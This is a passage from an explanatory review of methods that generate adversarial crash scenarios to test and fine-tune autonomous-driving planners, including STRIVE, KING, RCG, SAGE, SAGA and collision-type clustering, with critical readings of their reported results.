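| Adversary leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Adversary's unlikelihood | 963 | 323 |
| Crashes with a known way out | 83.5% for STRIVE against 73.4% | see left |

The bicycle-model search left about 102 of the 139 crashes avoidable, and STRIVE left about 116. The likelihood comparison is biased towards STRIVE because the traffic model that guided its search also scores the results. The search for a way to avoid each crash uses that model too. STRIVE also did better on two measures that don't depend on the model, acceleration and leaving the drivable area.

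The ego vehicle in this comparison replayed its recorded path, so the results don't show how much the traffic model helps against a planner that can brake. With a planner that reacts, the simpler search had to estimate gradients from repeated trials, which was about 40 times slower.

### What realism measures miss

Each of these measures can miss an absurd manoeuvre. A car that drifts gently into oncoming traffic has low acceleration, and its path may closely match a recorded lane change because the comparison does not include the surrounding traffic. Likelihood under a traffic model accounts for the surroundings, but it rates rare behaviour as unrealistic. For example, real drivers have to watch for parked cars pulling out, but STRIVE has difficulty generating this because its training data contain few cars that do so.

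Likelihood also requires a model that outputs probabilities. Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, propose a measure that works with a model that predicts only a single path. They change the model's weights until the predicted path causes a crash, while trying to keep the changed model consistent with its training data. Near the trained weights θ*, a change Δθ increases the training loss by roughly

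½ Δθᵀ H Δθ,

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The method forbids changes in the directions where the loss rises fastest, and limits the total size of the change. In one resulting crash, a car turns right too widely and hits traffic waiting in the oncoming lane. However, the training loss is an average over many scenes, so a model can still fit that average well and predict something strange in the scene under attack.

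Other studies compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the values in one set must shift to match another. If adversaries accelerate at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second squared and recorded drivers at 0, 1 and 2, the distance is 1. The measure pools the values, so it doesn't capture whether drivers had any reason to accelerate when they did.

### Two tests of avoidability

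STRIVE tests avoidability with a second optimization. It holds the other vehicles to their adversarial paths and adjusts only the ego vehicle's behaviour, looking for a path that is likely under the prior and hits nothing. It checks eight seconds of this path instead of six, so that avoiding one crash doesn't leave the ego vehicle in a position where another is inevitable. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scene.

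Hanselmann and colleagues instead let a privileged expert drive through each of KING's crash scenarios. If the expert gets through safely, the crash was avoidable, and the expert's driving can serve as the training label. With four adversaries, the expert failed to get through safely in about 20 per cent of scenarios for both AIM-BEV and TransFuser.

A crash can pass both tests even if no ordinary driver could have avoided it, because the tests use information about the future. STRIVE adjusts the whole ego path at once, with the adversary's complete path already known. In one of its solutions, the ego vehicle avoids a collision in a roundabout by never entering the roundabout. KING's expert uses privileged information to forecast how the adversaries will move.

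Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second when a van pulls out 30 metres ahead and blocks the lane. The ego vehicle needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who takes one second to react has only 15 metres left and hits the van at about 4 metres per second. An expert with access to the van's future path can brake at once and stop 14 metres short of it. The expert might even brake before the van moves, which would pair an ordinary parked van with a command to brake in the training data. A policy trained on that data could learn to brake for parked vans.

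A stricter test would be whether a driver who knows only what has happened so far could avoid the crash. Another approach is to select cases that the policy can learn from.

The opposite error is to discard a crash that was avoidable. A failed search shows only that this solver found no way to avoid the crash. Rempe and colleagues checked their test by trying many settings of the rule-based planner. On average, 29.8 per cent of the settings avoided the crash in scenes where the optimization had found a solution, compared with 11.8 per cent in scenes where it had found none. The test therefore separates easier scenes from harder ones, but it rejects some scenes in which even a planner that can't change lanes could avoid the crash.

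KING's expert crashed on 3 of 82 routes through crowded junctions, even though no search had made those routes harder. Some crashes that it can't avoid may be avoidable with maneuvers that its rules don't include. Keeping only the collisions that this expert can avoid therefore removes some of the hardest avoidable cases, which might have been the most useful for training.

### RCG: adversaries modelled on real crashes

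A traffic model trained on ordinary driving reveals little about how crashes happen, so in *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) used surveillance videos of real accidents. They selected 144 crashes from about 1,000 videos, excluding those that seemed unavoidable or had poor image quality. They estimated the paths of 385 road users with image-recognition software and labelled their manoeuvres as safe, neutral or unsafe, depending on whether each one made the situation better or worse.

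Of the 117 unsafe manoeuvres, 83 consisted of doing nothing. Many real crashes therefore involve someone who fails to react, whereas searching for collisions tends to produce drivers who steer towards the ego vehicle.

So few crashes are not enough to train a large network, so Stoler and colleagues began with ordinary recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They labelled each driver's behaviour automatically, using

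d = risk of what the driver did − risk if the driver had simply carried on.

Braking in time makes d negative and the behaviour safe, while cutting in makes d positive and the behaviour unsafe. A network learned to represent each behaviour as a point, placing behaviours of the same class close together. The team then used the real crashes to adjust a small part of the network.

To create an adversary, RCG uses a motion-prediction model to generate 32 possible paths for one vehicle. It keeps the six that come closest to where the ego vehicle drove in earlier runs, then chooses the one whose point lies nearest to those of known unsafe behaviours. This rule can replace the scoring in existing generators. Stoler and colleagues tried it in CAT, which normally picks the path most likely to cause a collision, and in SEAL, whose adversary can also react during the run.

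RCG made the adversaries' accelerations more like recorded ones. The Wasserstein distance between the two fell from 0.160 to 0.117 with SEAL, but only from 0.291 to 0.281 with CAT, and the distances for turning hardly changed. The recordings are of ordinary driving, so these distances don't measure whether the adversaries resemble drivers in real crashes. RCG's scenarios were also easier, with the tested policies' average success rate rising from 33.2 to 39.1 per cent with SEAL and from 32.1 to 39.2 per cent with CAT. Some of the gain in realism may therefore reflect milder adversaries.

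Stoler and colleagues then trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through rewards for its own driving. The table shows averages over seven test settings and four training runs.

| Training traffic | Success | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
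| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 9.2 per cent in success. The absolute gains are 3.6 and 3.0 percentage points, and they come almost entirely from policies leaving the road less often, while crash rates barely changed. This is plausibly because training against milder adversaries makes the policy swerve less violently. On ordinary scenes without an adversary, the gains were 1.7 points with CAT and 1.0 with SEAL, well within the variation between training runs.

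The crash videos seem to have helped. Without them, SEAL with RCG reached only 38.4 per cent success, slightly less than SEAL alone.

### SAGE: setting the balance at test time

STRIVE and RCG each set the balance between realism and aggression before generating anything. But a developer may want extreme cases for a stress test and milder ones for training. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a generator that lets the user change this balance without retraining.

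SAGE starts from a motion-prediction model, which proposes 32 paths for the adversary in each scene. The program compares these paths in pairs. A path that obeys the map always beats one that leaves the road or crosses a solid line, however aggressive the offending path is. Between two paths that obey the map, the winner is the one with the higher value of

R = w · aggression − (1 − w) · realism penalty,

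provided the difference is large enough to be meaningful. A formula makes these judgements, not people. For each pair, with winner a and loser b, training minimizes

−log σ(β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]),

where π is the new model's probability for a path, π₀ the original model's, σ the logistic function, and β a constant. The loss falls when the new model makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely than the original did.

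Nie and colleagues trained one model with w = 0.9, which favours aggression, and another with w = 0.1, which favours realism. To get a balance in between, they average the two networks' weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_real + λ θ_adv.

If a weight is 0.40 in the realistic model and 0.48 in the aggressive one, λ = 0.25 gives a blended weight of 0.42. The blended model proposes several paths, and the program picks the one that best fits the balance the user wants.

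The two networks started from the same model and changed only moderately, so blending their weights produces networks that also work, which usually isn't true of unrelated networks. Nie and colleagues prove that the loss of quality from blending is at most proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of weights. The proof assumes that the rewards have a single smooth peak nearby, which may not hold for deep networks. In their experiments, though, blending weights gave more realistic paths at a given level of aggression than averaging the two models' output paths.

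The generators were tested against an ego vehicle that replays its recorded path. The last three columns are Wasserstein distances from recorded driving. Lower is better in every column except the first.

| Generator | Successful attacks | Behaviour penalty | Line-crossing penalty | Acceleration | Speed | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 94.9% | 8.94 | 9.08 | 1.56 | 7.23 | 0.225 |
| SEAL | 63.9% | 3.02 | 11.61 | 1.54 | 6.96 | 0.202 |
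| SAGE, most realistic | 16.3% | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 9.31 | 0.054 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50.4% | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 8.47 | 0.079 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 76.2% | 1.43 | 1.08 | 2.10 | 8.09 | 0.184 |

Attacks succeed more often as the weight on aggression rises, as intended. SAGE has by far the lowest penalties for unrealistic behaviour and crossing lines. But Nie and colleagues trained it to keep such penalties low, and they fine-tuned the generator on the same 370 scenes they used to produce the adversarial scenarios. The most aggressive version did worse than CAT and SEAL on the Wasserstein distances for acceleration and speed, which it was not trained to reduce. Nie and colleagues interpret this as a sign of rare but coherent behaviour. It could equally mean that the adversaries drive less like real people in ways the penalties don't capture.

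The SAGE study also trained policies by reinforcement learning, with adversaries that became more aggressive and more frequent over time. In SAGE's own scenarios, the resulting policy crashed in 31 per cent of runs, compared with 37 per cent for a policy trained against CAT and 44 per cent for one trained without adversaries. Results with other generators were less clear. In CAT's scenarios, the SAGE-trained policy crashed in 30.7 per cent of runs and the CAT-trained one in 29.8 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. The SAGE-trained policy completed more of its routes in every adversarial test. The gradual increase in difficulty, rather than more realistic adversaries, may account for some of the benefit.

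Neither RCG nor SAGE requires collisions to be avoidable when it selects an adversary's path. RCG removed unavoidable crashes from the videos but does not check the paths it generates for avoidability, and SAGE's rules cover only the map, aggression and realism. Some of the crashes that remained after training may therefore have been unavoidable for any policy.

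## Grouping collisions into types and generating them by type

A generator can produce hundreds of collision cases, many of which will be near-repeats. If 40 of them are the same head-on crash on different streets, they probably reflect a single flaw in the planner. Sorting the cases by type makes such recurring flaws easier to find, shows whether the generator produces a variety of crashes, and lets the developer choose an even mixture for training. Once the types are defined, the developer can also request a specific one from a generator, such as a left-turn crash six seconds ahead.

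Researchers mostly find collision types by clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar unlabelled examples. They can also define the types beforehand with rules, which is more common when the aim is to generate crashes on request.

### Describing a crash by its geometry

Rempe and colleagues describe each STRIVE crash by two angles at the moment of impact: the direction from the ego vehicle to the adversary, and the adversary's heading relative to the ego vehicle's. If 0° is straight ahead of the ego vehicle, a head-on crash has a direction near 0° and a heading near 180°. When the ego vehicle runs into the back of a slower car, both angles are near 0°. The description omits speed, road layout and everything that happened before the impact.

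The grouping algorithm is k-means, which divides the crashes into k clusters, where k is a number that the user picks beforehand. Each cluster j has a centre μⱼ, the average of its members. The algorithm tries to minimize

J = Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖², where the inner sum covers every crash x in cluster j.

J is the sum of the squared distances between each crash and the centre of its cluster. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each crash to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its crashes and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

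Here is an invented example that uses only the direction. In three crashes the adversary is ahead and slightly to the left, at 10°, 20° and 30°. In the other three it is behind, at 170°, 180° and 190°. With k = 2, suppose the algorithm starts badly, with both centres among the frontal crashes:

| Round | Centres | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° and 20° | 10° | 20°, 30°, 170°, 180°, 190° |
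| 2 | 10° and 118° | 10°, 20°, 30° | 170°, 180°, 190° |
| 3 | 20° and 180° | 10°, 20°, 30° | 170°, 180°, 190° |

The third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. In each cluster, two crashes lie 10° from the centre and one lies on it, so J = 4 × 10² = 400. The algorithm recovered from its bad start here, but with more clusters it can get stuck in a poor grouping that neither step improves.

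Rempe and colleagues generated more than 400 crashes from various parts of nuScenes with many versions of their rule-based planner, then clustered them using k-means with k = 10. They named each cluster after looking at the crashes in it, with names such as "Head On" and "Behind". They assigned each later crash to the existing cluster with the nearest centre.

Keeping the clusters fixed lets developers compare two planners, or two versions of one planner, by the same collision types. But a new kind of crash is still assigned to the closest of the ten existing clusters. For example, a planner that has just learned to change lanes might start to clip cars beside it, and those crashes would be counted under an old type. A developer could look for such crashes by checking any that lie unusually far from every cluster centre.

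### Why raw angles mislead near 360 degrees

Angles of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, but k-means treats them as 340° apart. Suppose the frontal crashes in the example come from almost straight ahead, at 350°, 0° and 10°, while the rear crashes stay at 170°, 180° and 190°. The grouping with the lowest J is then {0°, 10°} and {170°, 180°, 190°, 350°}, which puts the frontal crash at 350° with the rear crashes only because the scale starts at 0°.

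Replacing each angle α with the pair (cos α, sin α) solves the problem. The pair is a point on a circle, and the squared distance between two such points is

(cos α − cos β)² + (sin α − sin β)² = 2 − 2 cos(α − β),

which depends only on the actual angle between the two directions. Between 350° and 10° it is 0.12, and between 350° and 190° it is 3.88, so the three frontal crashes end up together again. With both of STRIVE's angles, each crash becomes four numbers. A head-on crash and a crash into the back of a slower car then share the first two numbers and lie at opposite ends of the circle in the last two.

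STRIVE's traffic model stores headings as unit vectors, but Rempe and colleagues do not specify whether the collision features use unit vectors too. This matters for their clusters because frontal crashes, the most common kind in their results, have directions near 0°.

### A planner that could not change lanes

STRIVE generated collisions for Replay, a planner that repeats the recorded path, and for the rule-based planner. "Head On" was the most frequent type overall. Other vehicles cut off Replay far more often than they cut off the rule-based planner, because Replay cannot brake for a car that moves in front of it. The same generator on the same streets therefore produces a different mixture of crashes for each planner. This is useful for finding a planner's weaknesses, but the mixture does not show how common each type of crash is on those streets.

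Rempe and colleagues then tried 432 combinations of settings for the rule-based planner, such as its maximum speed and the collision risk it will accept, and marked the crashes that no combination could avoid. These made up most of the "Head On" and "Behind" clusters, and most of a cluster in which the adversary comes from the front right. Their concentration in a few types suggested a missing ability rather than a collection of unrelated hard cases. Because the planner cannot leave its lane, no change of settings lets it avoid an oncoming car in that lane, and it needs a new manoeuvre.

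This is a good demonstration of how to use clusters but weak evidence that they reveal unknown flaws. Rempe and colleagues built the planner themselves and chose it partly because they already knew how it fails. Its lane map contained no information about switching lanes. A cluster's name gives the position of the impact, but finding the cause also took the trial of 432 settings and some knowledge of the planner.

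The types also served as a filter. "Behind" had the highest share of crashes with no known way to avoid them, because the driver who follows too closely is usually at fault. Rempe and colleagues considered these crashes unrealistic and removed the whole type before tuning the planner on the rest. This keeps the planner from learning to get away from cars behind it. But every type contained some avoidable crashes, so removing "Behind" also discarded the avoidable ones in that type.

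### Crashes with the same geometry and different causes

Hanselmann and colleagues used k-means in a similar way on KING's crashes with four adversaries, after removing those that their privileged expert could not avoid. They made six clusters:

| Cluster | Crashes it contains |
|---|---|
| a | An adversary cuts in ahead, or the ego vehicle runs into the car in front |
| b | Head-on collisions |
| c | Collisions while merging |
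| d | Side collisions with oncoming traffic |
| e and f | Side-on ("T-bone") collisions at junctions |

Clusters a and b were the largest for both the top-down AIM-BEV policy and the camera-and-lidar TransFuser policy. The other crashes were spread fairly evenly, which Hanselmann and colleagues take as a sign of diversity. But the numbers are small. If this analysis used the same 80 routes as their main comparison, about 50 avoidable crashes remained for each policy, or roughly eight per cluster.

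Cluster a combines two failures that need different corrections. In one crash, AIM-BEV fails to keep a safe distance from a merging car. In another, it does not brake for a car stopped between two lanes. The two crashes look alike at the moment of impact because in both the adversary is ahead of the ego vehicle and points in roughly the same direction.

Clusters e and f have the opposite problem, because they can separate crashes caused by the same mistake. Hanselmann and colleagues show two crashes in which AIM-BEV enters a junction and fails to give way. In one it hits the adversary's side, and in the other the adversary hits its side. A small difference in timing determines the cluster, so counting failures by cluster would underestimate how often this policy fails to give way.

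Impact geometry is therefore a good way to sort crashes for inspection, but it is a poor substitute for the inspection itself. Describing each crash with more features would help. Rempe and colleagues suggest adding collision speed, but that would not separate the two failures in cluster a if the cars happened to hit equally hard. The description would also need to cover the seconds before impact, for example whether the adversary had just changed lanes.

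### Choosing the number of types

The algorithm always returns k clusters, whether or not the crashes fall into k natural groups. The user cannot choose k by looking for the lowest J, because the lowest possible J never rises as k increases. In the first example, J is 38,800 with one cluster, 400 with two, 250 with three, and zero when each of the six crashes has its own cluster. The curve of J against k bends sharply at two, which suggests that two is the right number. Real crashes often vary continuously from a glancing blow to a full side impact, in which case the curve may have no clear bend.

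Rempe and colleagues chose ten types because that was enough to analyse their planner and easy to interpret. This is a reasonable basis for a tool that people use to look through crashes. The fact that STRIVE has ten types and KING has six is therefore not evidence that STRIVE's crashes are more varied.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, also use ten. SAGA is a close relative of KING that adds a term for relative speed to the search's cost, and it attacks AIM-BEV and TransFuser++, an improved TransFuser. It groups the resulting crashes with k-means++, which differs from k-means only in how it picks the starting centres. The first centre is a random crash. Each further centre is a crash x drawn with probability

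P(x) = D(x)² / Σ D(x′)²,

where D(x) is the distance from x to the nearest centre so far and the sum covers all crashes. In the first example, if the crash at 10° becomes the first centre, the squared distances of the other five are 100, 400, 25,600, 28,900 and 32,400. The second centre is then one of the rear crashes with a probability of 99.4 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if all five had the same chance. The bad start in the table above would be very unlikely. Better starting points make a poor final grouping less likely, but they do nothing about poor features or a badly chosen k.

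SAGA's features are the adversary's position relative to the ego vehicle, the distance between them and an angle,

angle = arctan(Δy / Δx).

As written, this formula gives 45° both for an adversary 2 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left and for one 2 metres behind and 2 metres to the right, because both ratios equal 1. The relative position still distinguishes the two cases, so the angle adds more confusion than information. A greater weakness is that the features omit both vehicles' headings. An oncoming car and a slower car ahead can therefore have the same description, although only the first would crash head-on.

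The ten types nevertheless have names such as "Intersection Head-On" and "Roundabout Entrance Collision". These names depend on headings and road layout, so people must have chosen them after looking at the crashes. The largest type, side collisions on curved roads, accounts for 52.11 per cent of all crashes, and the next two account for 7.98 and 6.57 per cent. The largest type does not support the conclusion Wang and colleagues draw from it, that driving systems often misjudge traffic signals and speeds at complex intersections, because its crashes are side impacts on bends.

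### Measuring diversity

Cluster sizes can be turned into a single measure of diversity, the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of crashes in type i. If every crash is of one type, H is zero. Ten equally common types give 3.32 bits, the most that ten types allow.

Wang and colleagues report an entropy of 2.84 bits for SAGA and 2.51 for KING, and conclude that SAGA's crashes are more diverse. But the published shares for SAGA allow at most about 2.50 bits. Three of the ten types account for 52.11, 7.98 and 6.57 per cent of crashes, and entropy is highest if the other seven divide the remaining third equally. The reported value may come from a different grouping, since the paper mentions clustering trajectories for this purpose. If it comes from the ten published types, it is wrong, and SAGA has no advantage over KING's reported value.

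The paper also counts how many of ten patterns each method produced, nine for SAGA and seven for KING. If these patterns are the ten clusters of SAGA's crashes, SAGA should have produced all ten, and the count is biased against KING because the types were fitted to SAGA's crashes. A fairer comparison would pool both methods' crashes before clustering. Entropy would still depend on k and on whether the features capture differences that matter to a driver.

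Wang and colleagues say the clusters also guide the search towards different types. However, the objective that SAGA minimizes has terms only for distance, relative speed, separation between adversaries and staying on the road. None of them rewards a rare type, which may be why one type makes up half the crashes.

### Judging naturalness by collision type

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, use collision types to check whether their adversaries behave naturally. They train an adversary by reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step for closing in on the vehicle under test and a further reward for hitting it. A second network has learned to imitate recorded drivers, and the adversary also earns

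naturalness reward = (M − KL) / M, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where KL measures how far the adversary's choice of steering and acceleration departs from the imitator's, and M = 25 is roughly its value at the start of training. If training brings the divergence down to 5, the reward is (25 − 5)/25 = 0.8.

Hao and colleagues classify the crashes by five features: relative distance along and across the road, relative speed in the same two directions, and relative steering. They compress these with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with fewer combinations that preserve most of the variation, and then apply k-means. Unlike in STRIVE, the list of ten types was set before the clustering. Three of the types count as "counter-intuitive": T-shaped collisions, rear-to-rear collisions, and collisions from behind at extremely high speed.

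In 2,000 simulation runs, the full method's adversary caused no crashes of these three types, while an adversary trained without the naturalness reward caused many. The full method's adversary also hit the vehicle under test less often, in 42.17 per cent of runs compared with 62.84 per cent.

Whether a collision type is natural depends on the road. T-shaped collisions are very unusual on the straight motorway that most of the reported results come from, but they are among the most common crashes at junctions, and KING has two clusters of them. Filtering them out everywhere would remove much of what a policy needs to learn about giving way.

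Unnatural driving can also produce a collision of a natural type. Vehicles in Hao and colleagues' normal traffic accelerate at up to 2.08 metres per second squared. Their adversary reaches 6.25, well below the 10.58 of the version without the naturalness reward but still three times the normal maximum. Its reported steering angles go up to 94 degrees, which the front wheels of an ordinary car cannot reach. All of its crashes passed the test by type because the test covers only the collision, not the driving that led to it.

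### Why cluster sizes are not crash frequencies

In a bar chart of collision types, the height of each bar depends at least as much on the generator as on how important that danger is. STRIVE's search excludes vehicles behind the ego vehicle, so its "Behind" cluster is smaller than it would otherwise be. KING's routes come from junctions in simulated towns, which favours crashes between crossing vehicles. Changing either setting would change the chart without improving road safety or the planner.

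The mix of collision types also depends on the planner being attacked, as the difference between Replay and the rule-based planner shows. If head-on crashes make up 30 per cent of a generated set, the search found them easily against that planner. Estimating real danger would also require data on how often each situation arises on the road.

For training, a developer may not want the mix of crash types that the generator produces. If half the crashes are side impacts on bends, half of what the policy learns about danger will concern bends. A simple correction is to pick a type at random and then a crash of that type, so that every type appears equally often. This works badly when a type has only a few crashes, because the policy sees the same ones repeatedly. In Mirkhani and colleagues' motorway tests, repeating rare manoeuvres in this way made driving worse. A better solution is to generate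 more crashes of the rare types.

### Requesting a type of crash

*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the type of crash and the time until it happens. In STRIVE and KING, the search comes first and people sort the results afterwards. Each crash found that way is evidence about the planner that the search attacked, while a requested crash is more like a test that a given planner may or may not fail.

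The five types come from the crash categories of NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. A rule defines each type by the angle between the two vehicles' headings at impact, with a tolerance of 10 degrees: 0° for a rear-end crash, 20° for a lane change, 90° for crossing vehicles and 180° for vehicles travelling in opposite directions. A left turn across another vehicle's path also ends at about 90°, so the rule separates it from a crossing crash by how the vehicles approached the junction, which is from opposite directions for a left turn and at right angles for a crossing. The approach directions are a small but useful addition to impact geometry because they describe what happened before the crash.

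Chen and colleagues built COLLIDE, a dataset of 8,586 artificial crashes, to train a generator. They took ordinary drives from nuScenes and chose a point on the ego vehicle's recorded path between 4.5 and 9 seconds ahead. A program calculated where another car would have to be at that moment to produce the desired type of collision, then drew a smooth path to that position for a car already in the scene. It discarded the case if the path left the road or hit a third vehicle.

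The path is a quintic polynomial, a curve of the form

x(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³ + c₄t⁴ + c₅t⁵,

with a second one for the other coordinate. The six coefficients are just enough to fix the position, speed and acceleration at both the start and the end. Chen and colleagues say that this guarantees a physically feasible path. It guarantees a smooth one, but a smooth curve can still demand more acceleration or sharper steering than a car can manage.

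The trained generator works backwards from the impact, which it describes by a "collision pattern":

p = (Δx, Δy, Δθ, a).

The first two numbers give the attacker's position relative to the ego vehicle, Δθ gives its relative heading, and *a* identifies which car in the scene becomes the attacker. If a user requests an opposite-direction crash in six seconds, the network scores points along the lane centrelines and picks the ego vehicle's most likely position at that time. It then predicts that the attacker should be just ahead of the ego vehicle and turned by about 180°, and selects an oncoming car that could get there. Finally, a quintic polynomial connects that car's current position to the point of impact.

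Most trajectory models predict a few steps at a time, so small errors accumulate and the vehicles may miss each other. Starting from the impact avoids this and makes the method fast, at about 0.37 milliseconds per scene. STRIVE takes six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles, but it spends much of that time running the planner and adapting the traffic to its responses, which the faster method doesn't attempt.

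### How often the request succeeds

Chen and colleagues compared their generator with three trajectory models that also received the requested type and time. The strongest was C-STRIVE, which uses STRIVE's traffic model but not its search for collisions. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in a crash, and the share of those crashes that had the correct impact angle.

| Requested type | Crashed, Chen and colleagues | Right angle | Crashed, C-STRIVE | Right angle |
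|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 73% | 62% | 32% | 52% |
| Opposite direction | 77% | 90% | 21% | 75% |
| Rear-end | 84% | 87% | 39% | 93% |
| Junction crossing | 81% | 84% | 16% | 52% |
| Left turn across path | 90% | 76% | 15% | 18% |

Multiplying the two shares for each type and averaging the results gives the proportion of requests that produced a crash at the right angle, which is about 65 per cent for the new generator and 16 per cent for C-STRIVE. The gap mainly shows that adding a type label to an ordinary traffic model is not enough to produce the requested type of crash reliably. It does not show that the new generator is better than STRIVE itself, because C-STRIVE lacks the optimization that makes STRIVE's vehicles collide.

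The angle is also an incomplete check because it cannot distinguish a left-turn crash from a crossing crash, which both end at about 90°. Neither measure tests whether the crash happened at the requested time. "Rear-end" is ambiguous too. In building the dataset, Chen and colleagues use the example of an attacker arriving behind the ego vehicle, but they also describe attackers that overtake it and brake hard in front. Both have a relative heading near 0°, but the ego vehicle needs to respond differently to each.

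A planner that can react may avoid a collision that was generated against the recorded path. Chen and colleagues ran three rule-based planners through the generated scenarios, and the planners crashed in 29, 30 and 39 per cent of them on average, compared with 21, 25 and 24 per cent of C-STRIVE's. The new scenarios were harder in 12 of 15 comparisons, although the paper describes them as harder for every type and planner. The clearest exception is STRIVE's rule-based planner in rear-end scenarios, which crashed in 18 per cent of the new ones and 40 per cent of C-STRIVE's.

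The highest rate was 76 per cent, for the planner PDM in rear-end scenarios. This figure is hard to interpret without testing whether the crashes were avoidable. PDM may have a serious flaw, or many of the scenarios may involve a car that hits PDM from behind when it has no way to escape. STRIVE and KING both filter out crashes with no known escape, and the same filter would make requested crashes much more informative.

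### Tuning a planner on requested crashes

Chen and colleagues also used the crashes to improve PDM, by searching a grid of values for parameters such as the minimum distance to the car in front and the weight it places on progress. Their abstract calls this fine-tuning, though PDM is not a neural network. The table shows how often PDM crashed with its default parameters and after tuning on each set of scenarios.

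| Type | Default | Tuned on C-STRIVE's crashes | Tuned on requested crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 8.1% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Opposite direction | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.0% |
| Rear-end | 72.6% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Junction crossing | 14.9% | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Left turn across path | 27.8% | 20.9% | 20.8% |

Tuning helped with four of the five types, and most with left turns. But the two tuned versions never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points, and their averages over the five types were 30.4 and 30.5 per cent. Control over the type of crash therefore brought no measurable benefit for this planner. Chen and colleagues suggest that C-STRIVE's attackers, which often hit the ego vehicle earlier than requested, led PDM to change lanes more often, and that this helps against oncoming and rear-end attackers, but the differences are too small to confirm this.

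A planner with only a few parameters may be unable to benefit from a better mixture of collision types. Any setting that makes it more cautious at junctions also applies everywhere else, so it cannot learn a separate response to each type. A neural network could in principle learn such responses, so it is a better test of whether a balanced set of collision types improves driving.

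## Fine-tuning on a fixed set of generated collisions

Fine-tuning means training a finished policy further, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. The usual procedure starts with a search that makes the finished policy crash. A filter discards the unavoidable collisions, and an expert drives through the remaining cases to supply the labels. The developer mixes these examples with regular data, meaning ordinary driving examples, and fine-tunes the policy to minimize

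L = q · (average loss on collision cases) + (1 − q) · (average loss on regular data),

where q is the share of collision cases in the training mixture. The set of collisions stays fixed, even though the policy changes as it trains.

### KING's fine-tuning experiment

To build their training set, Hanselmann and colleagues attacked AIM-BEV with four adversaries on junction routes from four CARLA towns. They kept about 300 crashes that their privileged expert could avoid. They held out 20 per cent of these for testing, with no starting position of the ego vehicle shared between the training and test sets.

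The collision cases provided about 8,000 training samples, compared with 91,000 from 12.6 hours of regular driving. Simply merging the two sets would have made q, the proportion of collision samples in training, about 8 per cent. Hanselmann and colleagues set it to 40 per cent, so the policy trained on each collision sample between seven and eight times as often as on each regular one.

The labels mostly train the policy to brake. The expert drives at 4 metres per second, or 5 in junctions. It predicts the paths of nearby vehicles by assuming their steering and throttle stay constant, and it brakes to a stop if a predicted path overlaps its own. AIM-BEV has to learn this from a single top-down picture, which shows where other vehicles are but not how fast they are moving. Some labels therefore depend on information the policy doesn't have.

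The table shows the results on the held-out cases and on 82 short routes through junctions in Town10, a town not used for training. On each Town10 route, a hand-crafted scenario sends several vehicles into the junction at the same time. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

| Fine-tuning data | Crashed, held-out cases | Crashed, Town10 | Route completed, Town10 | Driving score, Town10 |
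|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% | 86.7 |
| Regular only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% | 86.9 |
| Collision cases only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% | 90.2 |

The held-out set included only cases in which the original policy crashed, so that policy's crash rate was necessarily 100 per cent. More training on regular data alone prevented three in seven of these crashes, and adding the collision cases prevented another two in seven. The fall from 100 to 28.6 per cent therefore greatly overstates what the generated collisions contributed.

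Regular data helped so much because the adversaries replay fixed paths, which the search had fitted to the original policy's timing. Suppose an adversary crosses the ego vehicle's lane 20 metres ahead and blocks it for 0.7 seconds. The original policy drives at 4 metres per second, reaches that point after 5 seconds and crashes. A policy that drives at 3.3 metres per second gets there a second later, when the adversary has gone, so it avoids the crash without reacting to the other car. Hanselmann and colleagues trained the regular-only version to measure this effect, but different timing may also explain one or both of the two further crashes that the collision cases prevented.

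The Town10 results are better evidence, because nobody fitted that traffic to AIM-BEV's timing. In 246 runs (three evaluations of 82 routes), the original policy crashed in 43, the version fine-tuned only on regular data in 48, and the version fine-tuned on both datasets in 20, so here the whole improvement came from the collision cases. Fine-tuning on collision cases alone reduced crashes further, to 15, but the policy completed less of its routes than before fine-tuning. Mixing in regular data recovered the lost progress and produced the best driving score, but led to five more crashes.

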